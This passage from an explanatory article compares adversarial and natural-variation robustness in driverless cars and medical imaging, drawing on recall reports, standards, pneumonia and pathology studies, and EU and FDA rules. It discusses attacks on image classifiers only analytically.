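With p = 0.5 and n = 10, these are 0.1% and 99.9%. Real moments are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

Memory doesn't explain the difference between the two cars that read stop signs, because two of the six attacks fooled the car with memory and none fooled the car without it. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which may give it more chances to read the sign than it would have in traffic. The results suggest that published attacks rarely work on a car they were not designed for. An attacker who bought the target model and tried many stickers on it might do better.

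### Glare, flood water and closed lanes

Regulators' main cases from 2025 and 2026 involve ordinary scenes, and none of the filings cites an attacker as the cause. The largest case is about Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust.

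Glare degrades any camera's image. The regulator is concerned that the software did not detect how degraded the image was, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. A system does not have to classify everything correctly in fog if it can detect when it is unable to, and then slows down or hands control to the driver in time. Tests that only count correct labels don't measure this ability.

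Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to the stage that typically precedes a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, has recalled its software several times, and not all the faults were errors of recognition. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a 40-mph road that detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down. A more robust image classifier would not have helped in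 that case, because the car had already recognised the hazard.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes failures at road works. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On one day in May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

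All the driverless cars had new software by the end of June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and suspended freeway trips. A second recall on the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Waymo did not yet have a remedy for that problem.

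The school-bus fix may not have worked either. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026, and most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

These cases show which scenes cause trouble but not how often, because the recall reports don't include the number of construction zones or school buses the cars handled correctly. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

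### What the rules require as evidence

Three documents divide up the risks, and none of them sets a minimum accuracy under fog or attack.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a camera cannot make out a stopped truck against a low sun. Engineers identify the conditions that can trigger such failures and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They have to show by testing that the vehicle handles known hazardous scenarios well enough. For unknown ones, the manufacturer sets a target for acceptable risk and gathers evidence from road tests and simulation that the vehicle meets it. Monitoring continues once the cars are in use.

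To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once per million kilometres of fog, test cars must drive about three million kilometres in fog without one. If fog makes up 1% of ordinary driving, that would take about 300 million kilometres of ordinary driving, so engineers have to seek out fog or simulate it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, often demands detailed evidence only after something goes wrong. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to provide the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also state how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

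ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Manufacturers derive the model's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, much as Dreossi and colleagues recommend. They must show that the training and test data suit the conditions in which the car will drive. They then combine this evidence with test results and monitoring plans in a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A robust-accuracy score could support such an argument, but only if the perturbations resemble ones that can occur on the road.

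UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, covers cyberattacks. It applies in the European Union, Japan and several other countries, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must have a certified process for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, take protective measures and test those measures. They must also monitor cars already in use for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

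Altered road signs are hard to place in this division. The threats listed in Regulation 155 mainly concern servers, wireless connections, software updates and the car's own electronics. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, which could include altered signs, though the list does not clearly cover them. ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to other rules but covers foreseeable conditions such as dirty or damaged signs. A stop sign with a child's sticker on it therefore clearly belongs under ISO 21448, while one with a sticker designed to fool cars might not be fully covered by either document, even though the car should stop at both.

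### Conflicts measured in driving systems

The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from simulated driving. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) trained networks to drive, with and without adversarial training, and let them control a simulated car. Each network drove 400 times at each attack limit, half in conditions like those in the training data and half in unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training made every network drive significantly worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn scenes. The networks with ordinary training drove best in all four test conditions. All the networks were small, with between 440,000 and 7.7 million weights, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

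*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) found the opposite for a system that plans a path from camera pictures. The paper's adversarial training method reduced the average error of the planned path under six corruptions, including snow, frost and low contrast, though two of the six were random noise, which is not semantic variation. A smaller path error also doesn't establish that a car would avoid more collisions, whereas the simulation measured driving itself. The two studies used different systems and training methods, and together they suggest that the conflict occurs with some methods but is not inevitable.

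Other driving studies compare resistance to attack with ordinary accuracy. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) tested detectors that convert camera pictures into a map of the scene from above. These detectors were more accurate than others on clean pictures but less accurate under adversarial noise. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that such detectors were generally vulnerable to attacks on an object's class but notably robust to attacks on its position. Neither finding shows that resisting adversarial noise makes a detector less accurate in rain.

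A system can also lack both semantic and adversarial robustness without any conflict between the two. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that camouflage patterns could make a detector miss a vehicle, and that environmental and sensor noise reduced the accuracy of two other detectors. *RESBev* (2026) suggests that one method can reduce both weaknesses. The method was trained on five disturbances, including PGD attacks and fog, and the paper reports gains against both attacks and natural corruptions. The tests included snow, darkness and another attack, none of which were used in training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods for traffic-sign classifiers, but only under snow and rain.

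The other conflicts are inferred from results on image classifiers. Training against pixel noise made some classifiers worse at handling rotation, but those experiments used rotations of up to 180 degrees, and a camera fixed to a car rarely tilts by more than a few degrees. Greater reliance on backgrounds could matter more, since a car may encounter objects in unusual settings, such as a pedestrian on a freeway or a boat on a trailer.

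Models trained to resist large changes missed the strokes that turned one handwritten digit into another. A sign reader with the same excessive invariance might read an 80 as a 30. Engineers could test for this by making the smallest visible edit that changes the number on a sign. They could also measure whether training a sign reader to resist stickers makes it worse in fog, which none of these driving studies did.

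## What medical diagnosis requires

A diagnosis from an X-ray can depend on a faint spot that covers one pixel in 2,000, whereas a road sign is dozens of pixels wide by the time a car has to stop for it. A model with excessive invariance to small changes may miss the spot, and a cancer can go untreated. The model also has to ignore much larger changes unrelated to the patient's health, such as those caused by a new scanner or a slightly different shade of stain on a tissue slide.

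### A faint nodule and a change of contrast

Suppose a chest X-ray has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and covers an area 40 centimetres by 40 centimetres. It shows a nodule, a small round spot that can be an early sign of cancer. The nodule is one centimetre across, so it is 25 pixels wide and covers about 490 pixels. It is faint, making each of those pixels 0.04 brighter. Erasing it changes the image by an l2 distance of 0.04 × √490 ≈ 0.9.

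Another scanner produces 10% less contrast, which moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards mid-grey, so black goes from 0 to 0.05 and white from 1 to 0.95. If brightness varies around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical pixel changes by 0.025. Across one million pixels, the l2 change is 0.025 × √1,000,000 = 25.

| Change | Pixels affected | l-infinity distance | l2 distance | Right response |
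|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule erased | 490 | 0.04 | 0.9 | Change the answer |
| Contrast 10% lower | Nearly all | 0.05 | 25 | Keep the answer |

The contrast change is larger than the nodule by both measures, and 28 times larger by l2. As with the handwritten digits, a norm ball that includes the harmless contrast change also includes the nodule, so adversarial training with that radius would make the model ignore a nodule added to a healthy X-ray. Even the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is large enough to include a nodule with a brightness of 0.03.

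A perturbation set built for contrast avoids this. It contains the pictures 0.5 + c(x − 0.5) for every c between 0.9 and 1, and the nodule is present in all of them. But c can't go much lower, because at c = 0.25 the nodule is only 0.01 brighter than its surroundings and a radiologist might no longer see it.

Accuracy can also hide missed lesions. If ten of 1,000 people in a screening programme have a nodule, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate, with or without an attack, but its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is zero.

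### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

The best-known evidence on natural variation in medicine comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking.

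| Training data | New patients, same source as training | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931, but within either hospital it was hardly better or worse than the model trained there alone. The extra performance came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking by hospital alone, without using the images, orders all those pairs correctly and, by chance, half of the 25% from the same hospital, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a ranking.

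Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. They also trained networks to detect pneumonia, using samples of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on new patients from those hospitals but not on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

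DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs also relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. These shortcuts included markers labelling the left or right side of the body, written annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

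DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work there too. For example, many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model that recognised portable X-rays could do well at all these hospitals without recognising any disease.

A model's performance can drop between datasets from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

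The source of the true labels can also change. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* describes classifiers that did well on a public dataset from a hospital in Guangzhou. When the researchers repeated the experiments with data from a hospital in Hainan, the average F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, fell by up to 0.19. The Hainan hospital had confirmed its diagnoses with tests for the pathogen, so part of the drop may come from stricter labels rather than different images.

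### Attacks on scans and tissue slides

The people who submit a medical image may have the most to gain from altering it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) fooled classifiers in three clinical domains, both with and without access to the model's internals. They argued that medicine may be uniquely exposed because its payment system creates incentives for fraud. For example, an insurer might use software to confirm that a mole looks dangerous before paying for its removal. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each removal could then alter photographs of harmless moles. A drug company could similarly alter scans in a trial so that tumours seem to shrink.

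Medical classifiers may also be easier to fool than classifiers of ordinary photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reached this conclusion, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises its two reasons. Medical images are full of intricate texture, which can make the loss rise steeply after a small change. The networks were also designed for natural photographs and may have more capacity than a medical task needs.

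The most detailed figures are for pathology. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer to identify subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer from tissue slides. They then attacked both with PGD. The table compares their AUC at three perturbation limits.

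| Task and network | Training | No attack | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
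| Stomach, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

An AUC of zero means that the network ranked every positive case below every negative one. The image changes that caused this were tiny. In a blinded test, observers noticed the noise in attacks on the ResNet only at a limit of about 0.19, more than 100 times the largest limit in the table. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is 0.38/255, less than half of one step in an ordinary image file. Saving the altered image in such a file would round the change away, so the attack as tested needs access to the software between the file and the model.

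Size and additional training data alone do not explain the transformer's advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and pre-training than the ResNet. At the 0.0015 limit, AutoAttack succeeded on 56.9% of image tiles with BiT, 48.7% with the ResNet and 13.3% with the transformer. They recommended transformers for large-scale pathology use because of this built-in protection. However, the protection disappears under stronger attacks. At a limit of 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded on about 55% of tiles with both the ResNet and the transformer.

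Pathology has since moved towards transformers for other reasons. Most foundation models in pathology are transformers. They learn from as many as millions of slides and supply features for many diagnostic tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, published in June 2026, points out that attackers can exploit the way a transformer relates every part of a picture to every other part. A universal attack is one pattern that works on many pictures, and a transferable attack also works on models it was not designed for. If many hospitals' tools share one foundation model, a single such pattern could affect cancer detection, subtyping and grading at once.

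### The cost at a new hospital

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested the pathology models at hospitals that supplied no training data. They tested the kidney models on patients from Aachen and the stomach models on patients from Bern. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUC by 0.006 in Aachen and 0.028 in Bern, and the transformer's by 0.020 and 0.031.

These losses are modest, and the smallest is within the variation between training runs. But the training limit was only about a twentieth of 8/255, and larger limits usually cause larger losses. The comparison also has no matching figures for new patients from the training hospitals, so it can't show whether adversarial training does more harm when the hospital changes or makes the models slightly worse everywhere.

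AdvDrop, one of the six attacks, removes fine detail from a picture instead of adding noise. Adversarial training against added noise left two of the three networks easier to fool this way. At AdvDrop's highest setting, the share of tiles on which it fooled the network rose with adversarial training from 55.8% to 75.8% for the ResNet and from 45.1% to 64.4% for the transformer, but fell from 70.0% to 51.6% for BiT.

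Like the other attacks, AdvDrop tests only for excessive sensitivity. To measure how often a model misses lesions, researchers would have to repeat the handwritten-digit experiments on medical images. They would add and erase small lesions and ask radiologists or pathologists to confirm the new labels.

### Robust models or access controls

One argument for prioritizing adversarial robustness in clinics is that people with authorized access may have a motive to attack. Access controls keep strangers out of a hospital's network, but the dermatologist in the insurance example is allowed to use the camera and upload the pictures. A misclassification could also be lethal, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues note. In their kidney task, protecting the ResNet against small PGD attacks barely reduced its performance.

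Anyone who can alter the pixels of a scan can usually do something simpler that a robust model wouldn't prevent, such as swapping in another patient's scan or editing the report. If the scanner digitally signs each image when capturing it, and the hospital checks the signature before running the model, the check will detect any later change, however small. This would also catch a dishonest doctor, unless the doctor changes what is photographed, for example by drawing on the patient's skin. But hospitals resize and compress images when they exchange them, which invalidates the signatures, and older machines may not support signing.

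Robust training also affects every patient, and nobody has altered the images of the great majority. The pathology figures allow a rough estimate of how frequent attacks must be before robust training raises the average score. Suppose an attacker alters images on a fraction q of days, at the middle limit. For stomach cancer, the adversarially trained ResNet scores 0.028 lower on days without attacks and 0.650 higher on days with them. Its average is better only if q is above 0.028/(0.028 + 0.650), or about 4%, which is one day in 24. For kidney cancer the threshold is about 3%. However, an average weights all errors equally, and an attacker may choose the cases in which an error does the most damage.

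Differences between scanners and hospitals affect every clinic that installs a model, while the fraud cases are hypothetical. It therefore makes sense for most hospitals to address natural variation first and to rely on signatures and access controls against tampering. Robustness to attack matters more when the person submitting the image profits from the model's output, as with insurance claims and drug trials.

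### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the two kinds of robustness in separate provisions. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, these systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. A separate cybersecurity duty covers attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with parts of the model). Manufacturers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

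The division leaves gaps. A new hospital's scanner is not an error or a fault, so a manufacturer could dispute whether the first duty covers a drop in accuracy there. The second duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses, so it may not cover a doctor who falsifies a claim, because the doctor is an authorised user. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in both provisions, which they say have received little attention.

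Article 15 asks for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum score. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

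The AI Act's high-risk rules now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The delay comes from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate those in medical-device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry group MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. The EU is also revising its medical-device law, and in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German testing association TÜV-Verband warns that this revision could still take medical devices out of the AI Act.

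### Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also covers the two subjects in separate documents. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (final version, February 2026) gives manufacturers the agency's recommendations on secure design and labelling, and on the evidence to submit before a device goes on sale. It applies to networked devices whether or not they use AI.

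The FDA's AI-specific guidance is still a draft from January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finishing this guidance and drafting advice on generative AI. The draft is not binding, and like Article 15, it sets no minimum accuracy under natural variation or attack.

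In its draft, the FDA asks for labels to list the compatible scanners and the accepted ways of taking the image. Labels should also describe the device's known limitations and break down its performance by patient group, geographic site and data collection equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. For the pneumonia model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, this breakdown would have shown 0.733 and 0.805 next to the headline figure of 0.931, but only a test at an outside hospital could have revealed the 0.815 in Indiana.
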